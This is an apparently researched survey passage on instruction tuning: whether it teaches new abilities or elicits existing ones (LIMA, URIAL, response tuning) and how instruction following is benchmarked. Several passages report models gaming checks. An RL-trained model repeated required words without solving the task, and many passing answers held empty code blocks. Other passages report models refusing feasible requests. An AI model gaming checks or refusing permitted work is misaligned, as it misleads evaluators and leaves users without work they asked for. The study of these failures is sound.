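The comparison favors SYNTH in some ways. Pleias ran each model only once. The two models that write SYNTH's questions and answers were trained on output from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the data benefit indirectly from far larger systems that had trained on the web. Producing the data also took computing power. Four models shared the data, and with a quarter of that computing included, the SYNTH model needed 2,379 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 945 and 1,019 for the others. Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which trained on about 36 trillion tokens and went through the usual post-training,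 still beat the SYNTH model by 4.7 points on the multiple-choice tests and 0.7 on the open-ended ones.

It is also unclear whether a single stage would work for a large assistant. The biggest SYNTH model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. When asked about 600 subjects outside its source articles, it declined to answer 67% of the time. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were correct, compared with 82% on subjects the articles covered. A comparable model trained on web text declined 7% of the time and was right about 81% of the time. SYNTH does not yet cover writing code or long tasks with tools. To get the 600-million-parameter model to call tools, Pleias had to train it further on 1.5 billion tokens, mostly examples of tool calls.

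## Does instruction tuning teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

When a tuned model writes a good tiramisu recipe and its base model only produces a request for a cake recipe, tuning may have taught the model to write recipes on request, or it may have brought out an ability the model already had from pretraining. For everyday requests, the evidence favors the second explanation, because researchers have got base models to answer with very little training, or even none. The question is harder for mathematics, requests with exact requirements, and new facts.

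### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which of the formats in its pretraining text to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough to tune a good base model.

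To test this, they tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on exactly 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from Reddit. They wrote 200 more examples themselves, all in the same helpful-assistant voice, and adapted the last 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions.

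Crowd workers then compared the answers of the tuned model, also called LIMA, with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good on 43% of prompts against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a copy of the same Llama model that Zhou and colleagues had tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs.

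These figures count ties in LIMA's favor, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time. The test prompts may also have suited LIMA, because the team wrote 230 of the 300, and the people who wrote them had been in contact with those who wrote the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set and rated 45% of the answers excellent, compared with 50% in a random sample of 50 prompts. But with only 20 prompts, they could easily have missed a real drop.

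Tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave its answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. More varied prompts also seemed to help, as they had in the research on task diversity.

This work's best evidence for the hypothesis comes from conversations. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues retrained it with 30 conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Thirty conversations are hardly enough to teach a model what a follow-up question is, so it presumably learned this from the many dialogues in its pretraining text.

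Thirteen of the training examples showed a partial or full refusal, but LIMA still gave safe answers to only 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues also concede that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer. A more basic limitation is that their raters chose the answer they preferred, which is a reasonable way to judge advice or a comedy sketch but a poor way to find out whether a model can solve hard problems.

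### A prompt in place of training

If tuning only selects a format, a good prompt might do the same. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote such a prompt in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* and named the method URIAL. The prompt contains general instructions for an assistant and as few as three example requests with answers. URIAL adds the user's request to the end, and a base model continues the text.

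URIAL's examples stay the same whatever the user asks and mostly show how an assistant writes, unlike those in an ordinary few-shot prompt. Each example answer acknowledges the question, gives some background, lists points in detail and ends with a friendly summary that includes any safety warnings. Lin and colleagues chose this style because base models shown plainer examples gave answers people often disliked, even when the facts were right.

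GPT-4 graded the answers to 1,000 test instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With URIAL, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the assistants that their developers had made from them. Mistral had tuned its assistant on demonstrations, and Meta had used both demonstrations and RLHF. Some of this success may be due to the style of URIAL's examples, since models used as judges tend to give that style higher scores. Even so, a base model that could not do the tasks would not have scored well on factuality or depth just by writing politely.

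### Training on responses without instructions

Instruction tuning shows a model which response goes with which instruction. To test whether this pairing matters, Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on the responses in the LIMA dataset with every instruction left empty, a method they call response tuning.

They also trained the model on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem from its title, then tested it on general requests. In another experiment, they did no training and instead adjusted the model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The table shows how often a judge model chose each version's answers over those of the same base model given ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA. Equally good models would score 50%.

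| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three handwritten rules | 24.4% | – |

Response tuning came close to normal tuning, even when Hewitt and colleagues removed cues that might have told the model what to do. One such cue is a response that restates the question, which would give the model the missing instruction. They estimate that fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do this, and removing the restatements left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%. The words "user" and "assistant" in the chat template could also be a cue, but replacing them with "A" and "B" lowered Llama's win rate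 only to 41.8%.

A model can learn to answer from responses alone if it already associates requests with suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested for this by taking pairs from the Alpaca dataset and checking how often

p(its own response | instruction) > p(another instruction's response | instruction)

Matching responses to instructions at random would give a pass rate of 50%. The base Llama model passed 80.4% of the time and the tuned one 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Tuning therefore did not improve this ability, although it greatly improved the models' answers.

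A base model gives all good responses a low probability because it predicts that the text will continue in some other way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a 1% chance to such a recipe, 0.01% to a biography of a chemist, and almost all the rest to further requests and other unhelpful text. Response tuning makes every kind of assistant's answer more likely. If it multiplies the weights of both the recipe and the biography by 100, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one, the recipe rises to about 50% and the biography to only 0.5%. The recipe is still 100 times more likely than the biography, but it is now likely enough for the model to write it.

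The ranking test is easy, however. A response about tiramisu shares words with a request about tiramisu, so a model can pass by matching topics, without using details such as the user's request for a recipe without eggs. But the test probably also makes the base models look worse than they are, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses, and a short response usually has a higher probability than a long one whatever its content.

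### Poems, chess and three rules

Response tuning still shows a model what a good answer looks like, whereas training only on poems does not. Even so, the poetry-tuned models answered general questions in prose. Asked how the American states got their names, the Llama version explained that the names mostly come from geographical features or early settlers. The models kept to the style of their training data only when a request resembled that data. A Llama tuned on school mathematics used that dataset's notation for similar problems, but its answers to most other requests showed no trace of the training except a tendency to end with four hash signs and a number.

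Chess was the exception, as models trained on chess games answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because games nearly always open with one of a few moves, so the model learns to produce them regardless of the request. The input may also matter, because it gave only the two players' ratings, which are little help in predicting the moves, whereas a poem is related to its title. Presumably, models trained on the other datasets learned to write something relevant after the assistant's marker and then stop, while those trained on chess learned to ignore what came before.

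With the handwritten rules, Hewitt and colleagues wanted to find out how simple the difference between a base model and a tuned one could be. For each possible next token w after a text x, they computed

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z

where p_rules comes from scores that the rules assign, and Z rescales the results to add up to one. The first rule makes the end marker gradually more likely as the response gets longer. The second always raises or lowers the same 15 tokens. It makes "I" and "We" less likely, for example, because the base model often began with them when it wrongly refused to answer. The third penalizes every token that the response already contains. None of the rules takes the meaning of the request into account.

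The three rules gave Llama-2-7B a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as the best single-task training achieved. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the end-marker rule, 14.3% without the penalty for repetition, and 16.3% without the changes to the 15 tokens.

The rules get a base model to respond, but they do not make it a good assistant. Its 24.4% win rate is well below the 50% that would make the two models equal, and its opponent was a small model tuned on 1,030 pairs. Hewitt and colleagues printed three of the rule-based model's outputs, and only one, an explanation of kickball, was really good. When asked about state names, the model gave general facts about the United States.

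An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated response tuning on four newer models and had people rate the answers. Raters found 90% of answers acceptable from Google's Gemma-2-9B and 84% from the smaller Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training datasets. An and colleagues also trained a Llama model on news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendlier tone, and it could then explain how to make an omelette. When they removed the requests from URIAL's prompt and left only the answers, base models did about as well as with the full prompt.

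### Instructions in the pretraining data

All of these results would be less surprising if the base models' training data already included instructions, as it does for many recent models. OLMo's developers had not deliberately added any, yet it gave results similar to Llama's. An and colleagues also tested response tuning on OLMo-7B, where it had a win rate of 37% against normal tuning.

Web text contains instructions even if nobody adds them on purpose. An and colleagues point out that pretraining datasets commonly include Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Some of LIMA's examples came from the same site. A base model may therefore have been trained on millions of natural instruction–response pairs, scattered among other text.

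This is consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is a claim about when a model learns its abilities, but it limits what we can conclude from the hypothesis. The experiments do not show that a model could learn to answer requests by predicting just any large body of text, and one pretrained only on novels might fail. When developers fill the pretraining data with questions and answers, as Pleias did with SYNTH, the hypothesis becomes true almost by definition, because the instruction training has moved into pretraining.

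GPT-3 is a useful case because it dates from 2020, before large instruction datasets were common. In the Self-Instruct experiment, it became far better at held-out tasks after being tuned on its own output. That output could not have taught it many new facts or skills, so most of the gain must have come from knowledge and skills it already had.

### Does more data keep helping?

LIMA's flat grades suggest that a model gets all the benefit of tuning from a small dataset. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that this is true only of style. They tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 or more examples of one kind of task and scored them on tests with right answers. On mathematics, programming, questions that take several steps and instruction following, scores approximately followed a power law,

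P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is the score, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the examples would multiply the score by about 1.15 each time. No such law can hold forever, since scores cannot exceed 100%, but within the range they tested, scores were still rising.

To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by error type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept declining up to the full datasets of 7,500 math problems and 2,700 multi-step questions.

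They also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o was given LIMA's judging instructions and asked which answer was better, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for LIMA's evaluation, at least for questions with right answers. A model can win by sounding like an assistant while getting most of the answers wrong. (On the multi-step questions the judge did prefer the more accurate model.)

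It is less clear that the copy trained on mathematics had learned to reason. In An and colleagues' tests, the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model, scored 55.7% on GSM8K when the prompt contained eight worked solutions, compared with the 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues got from 1,000 training examples. The models and test conditions differ, so the gap means little, but a base model of this kind evidently has much of the ability already. Training may have taught the tuned copy to set out its work in steps, as the worked solutions do. To establish that tuning created an ability, researchers would need to compare the tuned model's result with the best result anyone can get from the base model, rather than with the base model's result on a question without worked examples.

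Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a similar divide between style and ability. They tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. This improved the models' style and instruction following but did much less for their factual accuracy, programming and problem solving, a difference that crowd workers had trouble noticing.

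This result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. If abilities come from pretraining, copying another model's answers will transfer its manner but not its abilities. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a company can protect its lead by pretraining a strong base model. People sometimes cite the result against LIMA, and it does count against the idea that a cheaply tuned model can equal GPT-4.

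### Measuring how much a model needs to be told

Part of this dispute is about words. Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and Raghavendra and colleagues took them to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its highest possible score. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with something measurable. They ask how long a computer program has to be to make a given model reach a given score. In symbols,

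C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest P such that P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

where T is a task such as school mathematics, δ is the target score, θ is the model's parameters and P is a program, measured in bits. A program might contain a prompt, a set of training examples with code to train on them, or a LoRA adapter. The model itself and standard software libraries do not count toward its length. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks would require a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

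A program can store text in little space by using the model to compress it. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so the word "participants", at 8%, takes about 3.6 bits. A prompt or dataset is therefore short in bits if the model predicts it well. This length is the same quantity as the training loss, in different units.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's problems. Adapting Olmo3-32B with a program of only 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised its score to 72.2%. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, and the code for using a prompt takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, its prompt took up fewer than 700 bits. For Olmo3-7B, a program of 3,992 bits raised the score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

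Higher scores required much longer programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 151 kilobytes, and SmolLM3 needed about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score. This explains how Zhou and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues could both be right. A program of a few thousand bits can bring out most of what a model can do in school mathematics, while the last several points can take a program hundreds or even millions of times longer.

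Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the model's scores. By this account, post-training lets a short prompt achieve what would otherwise require a long program.

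However, the developers of both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the effect. A model trained for a test needs less help with it, but it might need more help with a task the developers had not anticipated.

The measure has other limitations. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure is an upper limit. It is even harder to estimate how long a program would have to be without the model, so half of the restated hypothesis remains untested. The measure also ignores running time and the effort of finding the program. For example, the rules of chess and a method for learning by self-play fit into a short program. With enough computation, that program can become a superb player, but no one would say that it could play well beforehand. A short program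 is therefore good evidence of existing ability when it is a prompt, which runs immediately, but weaker evidence when it starts a long training run.

### What changes inside the model

Lin and colleagues examined how tuning changes a model's choice of each token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the token the tuned model chose. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

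In this study, a token chosen by the tuned model counts as shifted if it falls outside the base model's top three. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, two of them tuned without RLHF, only about 5–7% of tokens had shifted. Most of these, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember", had more to do with style or safety than with facts. Shifts were also most common near the start of an answer. In one example, the correct answer was the Chihuahua, and the base model supplied the breed's name once the response had been started with "Thank you for asking! The".

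This is good evidence that the facts in a typical answer come from pretraining. But changing a small percentage of tokens can make an important difference. In an answer of 200 tokens, 22.3% is about 45 places where the tuned model departs from the base model's first choice, and the base model agrees elsewhere partly because it is given the tuned model's answer up to that point. A single changed token can also determine the rest of the answer, as when "cannot" begins a refusal. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which moves to change, and how, could be very hard.

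Tuning also seems to change how a model uses the request. Models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to earlier ones, giving some more weight than others. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wu and colleagues that tuning sharpens attention to the words of the instruction. If so, tuning changes more than the style of the output.

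A model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which takes in lists of numbers called activations and passes on new ones. Zhao and colleagues compared base and supervised fine-tuned versions of the OLMo 2 models and Mistral-7B, layer by layer. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the two versions' activations, where 1 means identical structure, stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. When the team fine-tuned OLMo2-13B themselves, the parameters in the final layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

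When Zhao and colleagues added LoRA only to certain layers and tested the models on GSM8K, adding it to the middle layers worked best. In OLMo2-7B, training one fifth of the layers, below the midpoint of the stack, gave a score of 37.5%, compared with 28% for training all of them. In OLMo2-1B, training only the last fifth, which is closest to the choice of words, gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. So the layers that change most are not necessarily the ones where change is most useful. These tests were of mathematics, and the best layers for general instruction following could be different.

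How much a model appears to change also depends on how researchers measure it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on each of four tasks, and its activations always had a similarity of at least 0.96 to the originals. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. After training on an inference task, the similarity of these features fell to 0.87 in an early layer and 0.56 in a late one. Some of the altered features had no apparent connection to the task.

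Chopra's model had already been instruction-tuned, so this experiment concerns further training on narrow tasks. The autoencoder was built for the model before that further training, so it may just describe the new activations less well. Still, the experiment gives reason to be cautious about inferring that little has changed when activations are nearly identical.

### Where existing abilities are not enough

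Models tuned on responses alone were worse at meeting detailed requirements. An and colleagues tested their models on requests that break down into separate requirements. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after normal tuning on Alpaca and 69% after response tuning, while Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%. In one case the user asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets with semicolons between them. The response-tuned model put the keywords first and used commas. A base model can supply the right subject and the right kind of answer, but it seems to need training on real instructions to get such details right. The 25 million bits that Olmo3-7B needed on IFEval are consistent with this.

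Paired examples also help models learn what to refuse. An and colleagues added refusals to the training responses but left out the dangerous requests that had prompted them, and the models learned to refuse many dangerous requests while still answering most harmless ones. The models must therefore have learned something in pretraining about which requests to refuse. But OLMo-7B, the model least likely to have seen instruction data before, refused only 68% of dangerous requests after this training, compared with 97% when the training included the requests.

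The clearest sign of new ability in mathematics comes from Vergara-Browne and colleagues' results. The pretrained SmolLM3 scored at most 58.4% on GSM8K with any of their programs, even with training on a dataset of 395,000 problems, while the post-trained model reached 82.8%. Practice on GSM8K's own training problems probably explains some of the difference. Later pretraining on another 3.2 trillion tokens may also explain some of it, if the pretrained version came from the end of the first stage, as in most of their experiments. But a gap of 24 points is hard to explain as a change of format.

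The amount of training matters. LIMA's dataset had about 750,000 tokens, while JetBrains tuned Mellum 2 on 47 billion, more than 60,000 times as many. Much of the data in recent recipes consists of long worked solutions by stronger models. Although a thousand examples can turn a base model into a passable assistant, billions of tokens of mathematics and programming may still teach it new abilities.

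New facts are the simplest case, since no prompt can bring out a fact that a model never encountered. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They asked questions that required a second step, such as who that artist's father is. Models that had first trained on other multi-step questions were better than the base model at learning and using the new facts. Supervised training can therefore add knowledge, although training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model give more false answers.

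## How well do tuned models follow instructions, and how is that measured?

The leading models nearly always meet one or two simple requirements, such as a minimum length. They become much less reliable as the number of requirements grows or the conversation gets longer. A model's score also depends on whether a program, another model or people judge its answers.

### Checking by program

IFEval, the best-known automatically scored test of instruction following, has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026). One prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

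Strict scoring checks an answer exactly as the model wrote it and passes it only if it meets every constraint. Loose scoring first removes the opening or closing line and some formatting, as Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues explain in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). An answer that opens with "Sure, here is the JSON you wanted" can therefore fail strict scoring but pass loose scoring.

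Programs grade consistently but very literally, so they sometimes fail good answers. In *CAPITU* (2026), a test in Brazilian Portuguese, a person reviewed a sample of the program's grades and upheld all 53 passes but overturned eight failures. In two of these, the program had wrongly counted "nos", which can mean "in the", as a first-person pronoun.

Programs that check whether a model followed instructions can also pass useless answers. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to satisfy such programs, then gave it a word problem about a flower shop with several requirements, including using the word "interview" at least five times. The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, without solving the problem. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), 82.4% of the answers that passed a check for code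 blocks contained empty blocks.

### Judging by model and by vote

Many requests, such as a question about how the American states got their names, have no requirement that a program can check. AlpacaEval includes that question and uses GPT-4 to judge the answers, scoring each model by its win rate against an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 tends to choose longer answers, so in 2024 AlpacaEval's developers added a corrected win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long. The correction does not stop a judge from choosing a polished wrong answer over a plain right one, as GPT-4o did with school mathematics.

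Other tests give the judge a list of requirements to check. This is closer to measuring instruction following, but judges miss violations. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with a program's on answers to prompts with ten instructions. GPT-4o passed 65.7% of the answers on all ten, while the program passed 21.3%. With five instructions, which the models followed more often, the gap was smaller (81.5% against 57.4%).

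Human votes are the third method. On LMArena, a visitor types any request, such as a toast for a sister's wedding, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which predict that model A beats model B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Voters, like model judges, tend to favor long answers with a lot of formatting, and they rarely check facts. Developers can also tune for votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental chat version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked near the top, while the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

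A vote records which answer someone preferred, and a model can win it while ignoring part of the request. Automated checks by a program are the best evidence of whether a model follows instructions, provided it wasn't trained on the constraints being tested.

### IFEval, IFBench and training to the test

By 2025, top scores on IFEval were close to the maximum, leaving little room to tell newer frontier models apart. Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9% in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025).

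Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that many high IFEval scores came from practice on its 25 types of constraint, so they built IFBench with 58 new ones. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires, for example, every third word to be in French. They added these constraints to 300 real user requests that had never been public. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50%.

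Open models have improved a lot since then. The table gives strict scores that Chang and colleagues published in 2026 for models with roughly 100 to 120 billion parameters, along with scores on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations. They ran the tests themselves for Rufus-Air, Nemotron 3 Super, GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, and took the other results from public sources.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
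|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.4 | 76.1 | 61.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 91.3 | 68.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-OSS | 88.9 | 69.0 | 45.3 |
| Solar Open | 88.0 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| Mistral | 84.0 | 48.0 | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 | 36.0 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 | 36.5 |

Every model scores lower on IFBench than on IFEval, by 17 to 50 points. Some of this gap comes from IFBench's harder constraints rather than from training to the test. But difficulty cannot explain all of it, because Mistral's model and GLM-4.5-Air score within a point of each other on IFEval and 14 points apart on IFBench, where they face the same constraints.

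Pyatkin and colleagues' training experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained one model on the same types of constraint as IFEval but with different numbers. For example, the limits on the number of sentences ran from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test's range, which suggests that it had not learned to count sentences in general.

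A high IFEval score and a low IFBench score suggest that a model has learned to meet particular constraints rather than constraints in general. A high IFBench score is harder to interpret than it was in 2025, because developers can now train models for that test too. Pyatkin and colleagues released 29 training constraints that differ from the test's 58 but exercise the same skills, such as counting and copying.

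### Many requirements at once

Small error rates add up quickly. If a model meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it meets all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To meet all ten 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each.

Misses appear independent only when each instruction's success rate is measured with the other instructions present. Harada and colleagues gave models 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. They measured how often a model followed each instruction when it appeared alone, then multiplied those rates to predict how often it would follow all ten together. The predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used each instruction's success rate in the presence of the other nine, the average error was 2 points.

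Instructions make each other harder to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code below a maximum length 97% of the time when that was its only instruction, but 2% of the time when it had five others to follow as well. After accounting for this added difficulty, a model's failures on different instructions are nearly independent of each other.

Vasileva tested 15 newer models, up to GPT-5.5, on as many as 12 constraints at once. For each pair of constraints, she computed a correlation that is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The average was 0.067. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer, such as two rules about the number of sentences.

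With eight constraints, models in her overall figures met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model met each constraint independently at that average rate, all eight would be met less than 0.1% of the time (0.407⁸). Much of the difference probably comes from averaging over unequal models. Even with independent constraints, a model that meets each one 80% of the time will meet all eight 17% of the time, and a model at 20% almost never will. Their average is about 8%, compared with 0.4% for a single model at 50%. Refusals also make failures occur together, because an answer that declines the task misses most constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the feasible requests that they failed.

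GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every constraint in 64.2% of its answers across all the feasible tests. Its success rate fell below half at seven constraints, and Claude 4.7 Opus's did at six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

These thresholds should not be taken as a general limit. Many of Vasileva's constraints are puzzles, such as writing without a certain letter, and the models failed 29% of the time on average even when given only one constraint. The limit on output length also affected the results, with Claude 4.7 Opus rising from tenth place to second when its limit went from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

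Models can follow many more instructions when the instructions are easier. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and rules for replacing one word with another. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Kutomanov also describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which models write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best models included 68% of them, or about 340.

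Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The success rate rose only about two-fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because models tend to fail the same prompt in the same way each time. Telling models to plan first did not help.

### The same request in different words

Users expect the same result when they reword a request. To test whether models are this consistent, Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt and counted a success only if a model passed the original and all nine variants. Three variants rephrased the prompt, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three changed a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

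GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions of only 78.4% of them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Wording explains only part of these drops, because some versions also made the task harder, such as by asking for "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400". When prompts were only rephrased, GPT-5 passed the original and all three variants 90.4% of the time.

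Some drop is inevitable when a model has more chances to fail. If GPT-5 had failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed all ten versions of only 66% of the prompts. It did better because its failures were concentrated in certain prompts. GPT-5 handled most requests regardless of the exact phrasing, but a small change was enough to make it fail on a minority of them.

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (Choi, 2026) tested smaller models on one task, deciding whether a passage answers a search query. Choi measured the standard deviation of each model's score across paraphrases of the instruction. Before task-specific training, this variation shrank sharply as Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, all with the same instruction, then reduced it by 54–71% in the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter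 models.

The same training made no clear difference in the 8-billion-parameter model. A second experiment, on product searches, showed that the scoring method can create or hide sensitivity to wording. Fine-tuning seemed to make an 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive when it wrote its answer freely, but the effect disappeared when Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Formatting errors were not the cause, since almost all the free answers were valid.

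### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

Ordinary tests cannot always show whether a model is following an instruction or just doing what it usually does with that kind of input. Older models such as T0++ often performed the usual task for an input even when the prompt asked for something else. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested recent models for the same fault by asking for unusual responses to familiar material. The model had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

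They first gave each model the normal instruction and kept the items it got right. The failure rate is the share of those items for which the model still gave the normal answer after being told to do otherwise. Without the first step, a model could get a low failure rate just by being bad at the task. The table shows this rate for Qwen3.5 models on one dataset of each kind, averaged over three wordings.

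| Parameters | Reading questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models could do the reading and sentiment tasks fairly well but almost always ignored the twist, while the largest usually followed it. The arithmetic figures for the smallest models mean little, because the 2-billion-parameter model solved only about 11 of the 180 problems to begin with. The rise to 17.7% at the largest size is more surprising, since that model solved 97% of the problems.

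Wording mattered here as well. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points across the three wordings, so it mostly failed to follow one wording and nearly always followed another. Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off the models' written reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Models would probably do better if they could first work out the right option and then pick a different one.

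### Long conversations and agents

MultiChallenge, from the data company Scale AI, tests models in conversations of up to ten turns. For example, a user who mentioned a nut allergy early on might later ask for a dessert recipe. A judge model then answers a yes-or-no question written for that conversation, such as whether the recipe avoids nuts. Other items test whether a model keeps to an earlier instruction, edits the right version of a document or contradicts itself. Rufus-Air has the best score in the table of open models above, at 65.8, which means it still fails about a third of the time.

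Kutomanov summarizes several studies in which models followed instructions less well as a conversation went on. In SEQUOR, a 50-turn test from 2026, compliance with a single lasting constraint fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last, and compliance with several constraints fell by more than 38%. A judge model scored the responses, so the real decline could be larger.

Models miss some instructions in long conversations partly because they have trouble finding them again. In a 2024 test called MMMT-IF, users scattered up to six formatting requirements over as many as 20 turns, and a program checked the answers. The share of requirements met fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average, so it is an easy remedy in long conversations.

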